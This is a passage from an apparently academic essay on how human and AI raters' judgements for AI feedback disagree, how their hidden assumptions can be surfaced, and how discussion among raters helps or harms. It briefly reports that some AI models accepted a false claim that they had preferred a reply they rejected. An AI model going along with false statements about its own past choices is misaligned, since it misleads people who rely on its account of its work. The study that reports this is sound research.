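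A filter can do better if it allows groups to differ. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each item has a separate correct label for each group of raters. The model assumes that a rater either gives her group's label or answers out of habit, regardless of the item, and it estimates how often she does each. In simulations with 150 raters, about 80% of them in a majority group, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It could also recover most of the minority's labels, while the older methods did worse on those labels as the groups disagreed about more items.

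However, Ivey and colleagues generated their simulated raters using the model's own assumption that everyone in a group shares one opinion. Real members of a group agree with one another only slightly more than with outsiders. The model would still treat a woman who disagrees with most other women as careless.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by checking effort separately from opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking at how long raters take and including test questions whose answers nobody disputes. Honest raters sometimes fail these questions too, so one failure shouldn't be decisive. Developers can also look at the pattern of a rater's disagreements. Someone who disagrees with the majority only about jokes is unlikely to be clicking at random, and the developer can ask for her reasons before removing her.

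### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Expertise looks like a better reason for counting some people's judgements more than others', and tempered equality allows it. But experts can also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate AI replies to people with mental health problems. The researchers wrote the prompts, varying the severity of the problem and how directly the user described it. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 prompts.

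The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Working alone, each then scored all 360 replies on eight factors from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers interviewed them afterwards.

The table gives two measures of agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. Researchers often treat values below 0.40 as poor.

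| Factor | ICC for a single rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Disagreement was greatest on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It also varied with the model that wrote the reply, so a developer can't assume its raters will agree as much on a new model's replies as they did on an old one's.

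Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the psychiatrists' three different clinical frameworks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. Psychiatrist B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply may end the conversation. Psychiatrist C, who gave the lowest scores, focused on cultural context and how little a model knows about the user's life.

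The clearest evidence for this explanation is the boundary ratings, which measure how clearly a reply conveys the model's limitations. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In the interview, C said that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

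The negative alpha for boundaries could come from either opposite rankings or differences in strictness. Jafari and colleagues say it shows that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But if one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though they never ranked two replies in opposite orders. The ICC used here also falls when one rater is stricter than another, or when the replies are of similar quality.

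The effect of a difference in strictness depends on how developers use the ratings. If a company releases only replies that score at least 3 for boundaries, a reply's release depends almost entirely on whether A or C rates it. If the company instead asks which of two replies is better, a constant difference in strictness cancels out. The study therefore raises more doubts about safety thresholds than about reward models trained on comparisons. A and B probably also understood empathy and boundaries differently, since B's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.90 and A's only 0.40.

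The study is also small. Jafari and colleagues call it an existence proof, meaning that it shows such disagreement can happen but not how often. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so their individual consistency is unknown. They also described their frameworks only after rating, and may have devised principles to fit the scores they had already given. C's rule about boundaries is more convincing than the rest because it closely predicts C's scores.

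### What expertise can settle

The disagreement over boundaries meets the test Kraus and Kroll propose for a real difference of judgement. If a clearer rubric required every reply to state that it comes from an AI, A and C would give similar scores, but whoever wrote the rubric would have decided the contested point. If the developer instead averages a 4 and a 2, the resulting 3 represents neither psychiatrist's standard.

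Tempered equality can't settle the matter by competence, because all three are qualified. Separating facts from values does help, as with the painkiller reply. Whether an AI model should keep reminding a lonely user that it isn't a professional depends partly on what such models are for, which medical training alone can't settle. Jafari and colleagues mention that the experience of patients, caregivers and peer support workers also bears on the question, and they expect that including such people would increase the disagreement.

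Longino lets authority vary with past record as well as training, and psychiatrists' record is uneven. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies which found that clinical judgement predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. A developer should therefore be careful about giving psychiatrists extra weight when they judge how likely a reply is to lead to suicide, even though this seems like a question for experts. Psychiatrists have a stronger claim to authority on questions where they regularly find out whether they were right.

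When equally competent experts still disagree on principle, the developer has to choose a standard or use different ones for different products. For example, a crisis line might adopt A's concern with immediate harm. Under tempered equality, the developer may make such a choice but may not present it as the experts' verdict. The developer should say whose standard it adopted and why, and the experts it overruled should remain free to contest the choice. Jafari and colleagues similarly ask developers to disclose which expert perspectives shaped a system.

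### AI models as raters and as simulated people

Experts and raters from small groups are expensive. An AI model costs far less and can either act as a rater itself or answer as though it belonged to a particular group. This raises no special difficulty for some tasks, such as checking whether a reply names exactly five artefacts. It is harder to tell whether an AI rater can replace a person who doesn't share the pool's assumptions.

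*SimBench* tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answer multiple-choice questions, using 20 datasets that range from moral dilemmas to economic games. Each model predicted what share of a group would choose each answer. The score compares the model's error with the error of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / equal-share guess's error)

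The error is the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The benchmark averages the score's denominator over each dataset so that an evenly divided question doesn't produce an absurd score. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than giving every answer an equal share scores 0. The best model scored 40.8, most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

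Training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided. *SimBench* attributes this to two opposing effects of the training, which makes a model better at the task but also concentrates its predictions on fewer answers. The models had particular trouble with specific demographic groups, especially religious and ideological ones. These weaknesses matter because a developer has most reason to simulate raters on questions that divide people and for groups that are hard to recruit.

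These results come from models available in 2025. Scores rose with model size and closely followed performance on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, so newer models probably predict people's answers better. But a higher score wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. In the joke case, 90% of the smaller group prefer the neutral reply. If a model predicted that all of them do, its error would be 0.10, compared with 0.40 for the equal-share guess. It would score 75 on this question alone, well above the best average in the benchmark, yet its prediction would leave out the 10% of the group who prefer the joke.

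Simulated individuals can flatten a group in the same way. If a developer asks a model to answer as ten members of the smaller group, and each answer reflects what the model associates with the group, the developer has collected the same stereotype ten times. Simulation is better suited to estimating roughly how a group might vote than to finding the unusual member who notices something new, as Wang and colleagues' results also suggest.

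Large numbers of AI raters can also give false confidence, because their errors may be correlated. When the errors of n raters have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters would. A hundred AI raters with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about two independent raters, and with perfect correlation they are equivalent to one. Human raters can share errors too, but a developer can recruit people with different backgrounds, whereas a hundred runs of one model share the same training.

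Using AI graders from several companies may reduce the number of problems they all miss, though the models could still have learned the same assumptions from similar text. A developer can measure how often graders miss the same problems by giving them replies to which people have raised sound objections, without showing them the objections. If two graders each miss 20% of the problems and their misses are independent, both will miss about 4%. If 15% of the problems get past both graders, the second adds little protection.

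Another problem arises when the grader was trained on judgements from the pool it is supposed to check. A grader trained on the larger group's preferences may favour the joke because those raters did. If the developer then cites the grader's verdict as support for the raters' verdict, the developer has counted the same assumption twice. In Longino's terms, the judgement still has only narrow justification.

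AI raters can nevertheless contribute criticism. An objection doesn't have to come from a person to be sound, and a model trained on the writing of many different people may suggest one that nobody in the pool thought of. People can then judge it on its merits. But a model's failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there is none, particularly on questions where it tends to miss what a minority thinks. Simulated members also can't satisfy the democratic claim, since the people they imitate have had no say.

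A developer could have a model list the smaller group's likely objections to the joke, then ask members of that group which of these they share, which misrepresent them and what is missing. If several members add the same objection, the developer has found one that the larger group overlooked and the model's list left out.

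## Bringing raters' unstated assumptions into view

Members of the smaller group can say what they find demeaning in the joke, but it is harder to discover what the larger group took for granted when it saw nothing wrong. Longino expects such an assumption to surface when somebody who doesn't share it objects. Most annotation methods instead ask each rater to report on herself while working alone, when she is least likely to notice her own assumptions. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger and colleagues similarly argue that people's values are mostly implicit, and that people need guided reflection or discussion to become aware of them.

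Without holding a discussion, a developer can ask raters for written reasons, or ask them to consider how their own lives affect their judgements. It can also infer a rater's rules from her labels, or change one feature of a reply to see whether her judgement changes. These methods can give critics specific assumptions to criticise, but they don't replace critics.

### Written reasons

The simplest method is to add a box for a rationale, where raters write a sentence or two explaining why they chose one of two replies over the other. The developer groups similar rationales and shows them to raters who chose differently.

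A rationale may also show what a rater ignored. In an example from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, someone choosing between mushrooms says she prefers one for its colour and shape, so a learning system can infer that she may not care about its weight. That inference is reasonable in this case, but it is risky when applied to a rater's assumptions, because people also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention.

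A more serious problem is that people may not know their own reasons. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Wu tested whether raters have the same problem. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. For ten of the pairs, participants then had to justify their choice on a new page that displayed the reply they had selected, but on four of those ten pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. Participants explicitly objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. When the page showed the other reply, which wrongly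 calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The experiment shows that a rater can write a fluent, specific reason for a choice she never made. These reasons resembled genuine ones in length and in how long they took to write, so a developer can't use either to identify them. But the experiment doesn't show that people invent 91% of ordinary rationales. Wu counted participants who criticised the displayed reply as missing the swap unless they said it was the wrong one, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, some of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. Many choices were also probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

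AI raters can have a similar problem. Wu told 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their choice, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, acceptance rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

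*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows that raters' written reasons often mention real differences between replies. The researchers developed software that finds features on which two replies differ, and compared those features with the reasons people had written for 5,000 choices. According to an AI judge, 60.4% of the reasons matched at least one feature the software had found in the pair, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted random features it hadn't found there. But the software lists differences whether or not they affected anyone's choice, so a match doesn't show why the rater chose a reply. Wu's participants could also describe the displayed reply accurately while defending a choice they hadn't made.

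Critics can assess a rater's reason without knowing whether it caused her vote. If she writes that a reply gives the wrong dose, and it does, her objection is sound even if she actually voted against the reply because of its tone. But a stated reason that didn't cause the vote is a problem for a developer looking for the assumptions behind votes. Critics could refute that reason without changing the rater's later votes, and nobody would have examined the assumption that did cause her vote.

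Developers can reduce this risk by keeping both replies on the screen and asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, as Wu suggests. They can also test the reasons raters give. If a rater says she rejected a reply because it was too long, the developer can show her a shorter version later.

### Reflexive annotating

Reflexive annotating asks raters to consider how their own background affected a judgement, as well as what they noticed in the text. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried this with 30 crowdworkers and interviewed five of them afterwards. They adapted a tool that helps people map their social identity, and divided the task into three tiers:

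- In Tier 1, participants described their ethnicity, gender and ability.
- In Tier 2, they noted how each of these had helped or harmed them, for example in education, work or relationships.
- In Tier 3, they rated the fairness of a job advertisement for a secretary and an advertisement for a beauty product. They then reread each text, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, attached aspects of their identity to them, and explained the connection.

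Participants named different aspects of their identity for different texts. One Black woman linked her gender to the job advertisement's reference to a male-dominated executive team. In the beauty advertisement, she linked her ethnicity to a passage that she thought presented non-white skin as inferior. A demographic form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity, but not which one mattered to her reading of each passage. She and other participants also wrote about what they might be missing. She said that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs.

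Some participants had second thoughts. One described the job advertisement as "very fair", but later wrote that requiring native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. She had found a questionable assumption without help from a critic. But the task collected her fairness rating before she reflected on it, so a developer who kept only the ratings would have missed her objection.

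Some assumptions remained unstated even in a task designed to draw them out. One participant highlighted the word "exclusive" in the beauty advertisement and commented only that the advertisement used it, without saying whether she approved. Another explained in her interview that she hadn't said considering women's input was good because she thought this was obvious.

The task could also be upsetting. One man said remembering his childhood could be "a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty when she thought about her privilege, and another was uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she received reassurance about how Prolific would use it. Some participants wrote very little, in one case just "Women". Arzberger and colleagues call this strategic withdrawal, meaning that participants chose not to put more effort or emotion into the task. That is plausible, but someone hurrying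 to finish could have given the same answer.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that reflecting on identity caused the second thoughts; rereading the advertisement might have been enough. With 30 participants, it also can't show how common such second thoughts are or whether they would improve a model. The researchers deliberately filled both texts with cues about fairness, so ordinary AI replies might prompt much less reflection. They also acknowledge that some participants may have written what they thought was expected.

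### Whether asking about identity changes the rating

Every participant thought about ethnicity, gender and ability before rating anything, so the study can't show whether those questions changed the ratings. They may have. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* draws on decades of behavioural research suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. Tier 2 was meant to bring identity to mind. A woman who has just listed the ways her gender affected her career may judge the job advertisement more harshly than she would have before making the list.

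Such a change could be an improvement or a distortion. The questions might remind her of something relevant, or suggest that the researchers expect her to find sexism. A developer could test whether ratings change at all by asking a random half of its raters the identity questions before they rate and the other half afterwards.

This would require more people than Arzberger and colleagues recruited. Suppose that ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 points across raters. With 15 raters in each half, the average ratings of the two halves would have to differ by about 1.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a half-point difference with the same probability would take about 90 raters in each half. Until the developer has run such a test, it is safer to collect a rating, ask about identity, and then let the rater give a second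 rating. The developer should keep both ratings.

### Inferring a rater's rules from her labels

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asks raters only for their labels and uses them to build an Annotator Policy Model for each rater, a simple model of how she seems to decide whether a text is safe. In the main version, an AI model first lists the words and phrases relevant to safety in many texts. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. Finally, an algorithm finds a short set of rules that reproduces most of the rater's labels. One rule might be "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions". An alternative version gives each concept a weight and adds the weights up.

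The researchers tested the method on five AI models acting as raters. On held-out texts, the policy models reproduced between 71% and 83% of these raters' labels. In another test, they instructed one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the policy models recovered this difference from the labels alone. They also had an AI model edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a policy model's verdict. In most cases, the AI rater's verdict on the edited text matched the policy model's. Some edits were poor, however, and only added a disclaimer to otherwise unchanged text.

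Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the raters of chatbot conversations in the smaller part of DICES. They compared each rater's rules with rules learned from experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

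The researchers distinguish three sources of disagreement, each of which calls for a different response:

| Source | What has happened | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Raters misunderstood the task or carried it out wrongly | Improve training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity | The wording of the guidelines allows different readings | Clarify the guidelines |
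| Value pluralism | Raters hold different views about what is harmful | Deliberate about how to accommodate them |

The distinction is useful, but labels alone can't show which source caused a disagreement. A rater who believes that a chatbot should never chat pleasantly with a hostile user may give the same labels as one who misread the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues treat objections to changing the subject as policy ambiguity when individuals differ from the experts, but treat a similar objection as value pluralism when it separates age groups. In the latter case, the rules for Millennial raters, unlike those for older raters, flagged a conversation in which the chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then moved on. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity and pluralism overlap, and that their method shows what raters disagree about but not why, so a developer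 still has to ask some of the raters for their reasons.

The method's design also limits the rules it can find. A policy model can use only the concepts on its list, and a concept can count towards "unsafe" but never towards "safe". The model therefore can't directly represent the rule of a rater who accepts a slur when a teacher quotes it in a lesson. The policy models reproduced 90% of the original human labels in one dataset and 76% in another. But those labels belong to each dataset as a whole, so these figures don't measure how well the rules describe any one person.

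Other methods describe a whole dataset instead of one rater. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses recorded preferences into a short list of written principles. Movva and colleagues convert each reply in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. From these results, a neural network learns 32 recurring differences, about four of which appear in a typical pair. An AI model names each difference from examples, and a regression estimates how much it changes a reply's chance of being preferred, allowing for length. Across seven datasets, predicting preferences from these differences improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a conventional reward model did.

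The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes made replies more likely to win on Reddit and Arena, but less likely to win in a dataset from Anthropic. A developer that consulted existing data about its joke could therefore find that the joke helps or hurts, depending on the dataset.

These patterns are correlations, and the obvious explanation for one may be wrong. In a dataset of conversations about values, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was generally irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the lower win rate need not mean that the raters didn't care about the environment.

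On Arena, the same method showed that people strongly disliked refusals, even when the alternative was harmful. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels, which raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%) without noticeably lowering its other scores. Reversing labels is a good way to repair a dataset, but a developer could just as easily use it to overrule an assumption without hearing from anyone who holds it.

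### Changing one feature at a time

Labels can't reveal a preference about something that never varies in the data. If a dataset has no jokes about the larger group, no analysis of the votes will show how that group reacts to being mocked, so the developer has to add such jokes.

A paired case consists of two versions of a reply that differ in one feature. The developer gives each version to a random half of the raters and compares the results. The hiring experiment that Lee and Schunn describe worked in a similar way, by swapping the candidates' genders.

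Showing each version to a random half of the raters measures the effect on the group. To learn about one rater, the developer must show her both versions, and she may notice and deliberately answer consistently. Mixing the two versions in with many other items makes this less likely.

The developer also needs to know how often raters change their answers for no apparent reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes repeating items in separate sessions. Suppose a rater reverses 20% of her choices when she sees identical pairs again. If she reverses 25% after the developer changes a feature, that feature may have had little effect, but a 60% reversal rate would be hard to attribute to inconsistency. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters from real data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

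Consistent raters may still interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on, and all three could pass every repetition test. A developer can distinguish these interpretations with a paired case, in which two responses are identical except that one adds a sentence of comfort containing no information or advice. The added sentence should raise the second rater's score more than the others'.

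The main weakness of paired cases is that somebody has to think of the feature to change. A developer can take ideas from rationales and inferred rules, but a feature that never occurred to the raters probably won't appear in either, so the developer also needs ideas from people outside the pool. Changing one feature can also change others. For example, a joke about accountants may be less funny when it is about dentists.

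### The joke, examined in two ways

Suppose the developer asks for written reasons in the joke case. Most members of the smaller group write that the joke makes fun of people like them, which the developer couldn't tell from the votes alone. Those in the larger group who prefer the joke write that it is "warmer" or "more fun". They don't mention their assumption that the people in the joke won't mind, because nobody in the larger group had to think about it, so the developer doesn't learn of it.

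The developer then writes a second version in which the joke is about the larger group. Half of the raters compare the original joke with the neutral reply, and the other half compare the new joke with the same reply. Suppose that support for the joke falls from 80% to 35% in the larger group and rises from 10% to 60% in the smaller group. Both groups evidently care who the joke is about. Many members of the larger group considered teasing friendly only when it was aimed at somebody else, though none of them had written this. If their support had stayed at 80%, they would seem to accept teasing even when it was aimed at them.

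The developer would have to repeat the test with several jokes, in case the second version was just a worse joke. It would also need more people from the smaller group. In a pool of 100 raters, ten belong to that group, so only five of them would rate each version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 40% to 60%, the developer would need about 95 people from the group for each version.

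By writing the second version, the developer in effect asks the larger group a question a critic might ask: would you still call this friendly if it were about you? The paired case shows how the group's votes change, but a critic could also hear the group's answer and respond to it.

### What to record and what it costs

For a disputed judgement, the developer should keep the original rating, the rater's reason, the passage the reason concerns and any later rating. People who want to criticise the judgement need this information, but they seldom need the rater's personal history. A rater may still mention her experience when it is part of her reason.

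Research on prediction also suggests that a long personal profile may not be worth collecting. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit users' other comments to predict whether they would blame the person who posted about a personal conflict. Five comments on similar topics worked better than 30, and selecting comments by type, such as demographics or attitudes, didn't beat drawing on all of them. Accuracy with five comments was only 71.4%, when about 70% of all verdicts cleared the poster. Predicting a verdict also doesn't explain it, but the study gives developers little reason to ask for more personal information than the item requires.

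Written reflections are harder to anonymise than demographic forms. A developer can replace an exact age with an age range, but a rater who mentions her illness, her village and her job may identify herself in a single sentence. Arzberger and colleagues warn that combining separate details can reveal sensitive traits. The developer should store identity information apart from the ratings. Before anyone else reads a rationale, it should remove personal details that critics don't need. It should also pay raters in full when they skip a personal question, because otherwise someone who needs the money can't freely refuse.

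Participants in the reflexive annotating study took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, so judging two texts cost about £4.80 per person, or £2.40 a text. This excludes platform fees and the time spent reading the answers. The cost per text would fall if each person judged more texts after completing the first two tiers. A short rationale that takes one minute to write costs 15p at the same rate. Inferring a rater's rules from her labels takes no extra time from her, but it requires many labels. Each extra version in a paired case costs as much as another ordinary judgement.

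Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving reflexive annotating for high-stakes or contested cases. If a developer had 10,000 comparisons, using the method on all of them would cost £24,000 even with one rater for each. The developer could instead collect short rationales from five raters on each of the 1,000 most divisive comparisons, for £750, and use reflexive annotating with five raters on 50 of those, for £600. But choosing divisive comparisons would miss any assumption that everyone in the pool shares, because it causes no disagreement. The developer should also spend part of the budget on showing people outside the pool some comparisons where the raters all agreed.

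## Having raters criticise each other's judgements

A rater who writes down why she preferred the joke gives critics something to answer, but she can learn from their answers only if she sees them. The obvious next step is to let raters read and dispute each other's reasons. Developers have a reasonable statistical argument for keeping raters apart: pooling judgements works best when people make different mistakes, and people who talk to each other may start making the same ones. But Longino's theory supports letting raters criticise each other, because a judgement that nobody has criticised isn't objective in her sense, however many people share it.

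### Why pooling needs independent errors

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for separate judgements in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. It assumes that each of n people (an odd number, to avoid ties) has the same probability p of being right, and that p is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so that one person's mistake is no evidence that another person has made one. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1:

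P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each rater has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a reply contains a dangerous instruction, the majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters about 98%.

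Now suppose that 30% of the replies are misleading because the raters share a false assumption, for example that a certain household chemical is harmless. Each rater is right only 20% of the time on these replies and 77% of the time on the rest, so the average rater is still right about 60% of the time. A majority vote of 101 raters now gets almost every ordinary reply right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy is about 70%, and hiring another thousand raters from the same pool wouldn't raise it.

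A more varied pool may not help either if its members only vote. Suppose ten of the 101 raters don't share the assumption and are right about the misleading replies 80% of the time. On a typical misleading reply, about 26 raters would vote correctly and be outvoted. In a discussion, one of the ten might persuade the others just by explaining what the chemical does.

But discussion can also undo the accuracy gained by voting. If all 101 raters adopted the first speaker's view, the group would be only as accurate as one person, at 60%. If discussion instead corrected the raters' judgements of half the misleading replies and made no other judgements worse, accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%.

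The theorem applies only where there is a right answer, so it can't settle whether one person's humiliation outweighs other people's amusement. Independence still matters for such questions, because a developer that wants to know how many people object to the joke has to ask them before they hear each other's views.

### How discussion can go wrong

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people may conform even when nobody offers them an argument. His participants said which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants gave the actors' answer about a third of the time, although people working alone almost never made this mistake. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) that participants went wrong only about a quarter as often when one of the actors gave the right answer.

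Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that members of uniform groups tend to keep dissent to themselves, and may do so even when the consensus they are protecting doesn't exist.

Status creates a similar problem. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), two trained annotators labelled messages between patients and healthcare providers. Senior investigators then led meetings to settle disagreements, and the team used the consensus labels as the gold standard. The investigators had relevant expertise, which can count under tempered equality. But an annotator may give way in such a meeting because she heard a better argument or because she is deferring to a senior colleague, and the consensus label is the same in both cases.

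Discussion among people who already agree can push them further in the same direction. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss political issues in small groups with people from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more uniform. If members of the larger group discussed the joke only among themselves, they might become more certain that it was friendly.

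This finding raises a difficulty for standpoint theory, which relies on shared reflection among people in the same position. Members of the smaller group who talk among themselves might turn a vague discomfort into a well-argued objection or an exaggerated one. The developer would have to put the objection to people outside the group to find out whether it is exaggerated.

When raters share their estimates, the group's average can become more accurate while its majority verdict becomes wrong. Suppose raters must flag a reply if more than 50% of readers would misunderstand it, and the true figure is 52%. Five raters privately estimate 10%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%. Their average is 44%, but four of the five correctly flag the reply. After seeing each other's estimates, they revise them to 40%, 49%, 49%, 49% and 49%. The average rises to 47.2%, which is closer to the true figure, but now nobody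 flags the reply.

### What happened when raters discussed their labels

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested a full discussion procedure on 316 crowdworkers in the United States. In one task, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the other, they used written definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

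Each worker first labelled ten texts alone and highlighted the evidence. Software then put workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They argued in two rounds of text chat under pseudonyms. Finally, each worker chose a label again or marked the case as irresolvable, and saw the others' new answers only later.

The researchers had correct answers for 25 of the sentences about people and places. On these, workers were significantly more accurate after discussion than before it. Another 26 workers saw how their group had voted but couldn't discuss the case, and 24 only looked at it again. Neither group improved detectably. The improvement therefore seems to have come from exchanging reasons, although with so few people the researchers could have missed a small benefit from seeing votes.

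Many disagreements remained after discussion. Groups were less likely to settle a case when their members attributed the disagreement to personal taste, differing definitions or contradictory evidence in the text. When groups settled a case that had a known answer, they were more likely to be right if they thought the text lacked context, and less likely if they thought it needed more expertise. Workers' comments suggest why some discussions succeeded. One worker wrote that others had "pointed out things that some of us had assumed in the sentence".

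Surprisingly, groups whose members all wrote about the same amount settled fewer cases, and were less often right about those they did settle. This could be because some of the other groups had a well-informed member who explained the answer at length, or because members argue most evenly over the hardest cases. The result therefore doesn't show that developers should let one person dominate.

Schaekermann and colleagues also conclude that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups that began two against one were about as likely to adopt the majority's label as not. This is weak evidence, because the groups that didn't adopt the majority's label include those that never agreed. If 50 groups out of 100 adopted the majority's label, 5 adopted the dissenter's and 45 stayed divided, the majority would have won ten times as often as the dissenter, but by this measure there would still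 be no groupthink. The researchers also offered a bonus for each case in which the whole group voted for the correct answer, which gave workers a reason to converge.

Being able to reply to another rater's reasons seems to matter, as well as seeing them. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system that paired workers who had given opposing answers and started their chat with the justifications each had written. On a task about relations between people and places, workers' accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points under an older method that let them reconsider after one round of argument. More broadly, though, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes the results of research on social influence in human crowds as mixed.

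Sharing evidence can help only if people have different evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words that led to each label. The researchers measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The overlap was at least 0.3 in 73.1% of cases where the two chose different labels, and at least 0.5 in 58.2%. Many annotators had evidently noticed the same words but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places. Pointing out the words again won't change their minds, so a useful discussion of such a post has to be about where the line belongs.

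### When a group labels differently from its members

Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, found that people chose different labels together than they had alone. Six annotators, one of whom was also observing for the research team, labelled sentences from Twitter and Reddit for prejudice against autistic people and discussed their disagreements after each round. In a final online session, they labelled sentences alone and then with two different partners.

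Half of the annotators, working alone in an earlier round, had marked certain sentences as prejudiced against disabled people but not against autistic people in particular. When they labelled together, they marked these sentences only as explicitly anti-autistic. In a group, they also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" and chose "unrelated" instead.

The shift away from "not ableist" looks like pressure, since few people want to defend a possible insult in front of colleagues. Another change looks more like persuasion, because the new label came with a reason that others can examine. The annotators first classed a scientific sentence about the "atypical" responses of autistic children as implicitly ableist, then reclassified it as explicitly ableist after discussing the idea that there is one normal kind of brain from which autistic people deviate. A study of six people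 can't show how often either kind of change happens, and the label definitions also changed between rounds.

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, let participants change the categories as well as the labels. The 79 participants, many of them activists or journalists, came from 35 countries and helped label news reports of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women. In the first workshop, participants labelled up to three articles alone and then discussed them in rooms of five to ten people. They proposed new categories, including one for passive phrasing that excuses the killer. In one room, participants found six problems in an example article that the organisers had already labelled.

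People from different countries also found that they couldn't all use the same categories. The organisers' English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase with a long history of excusing such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The organisers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English, with rooms of three to five people from the same country or region.

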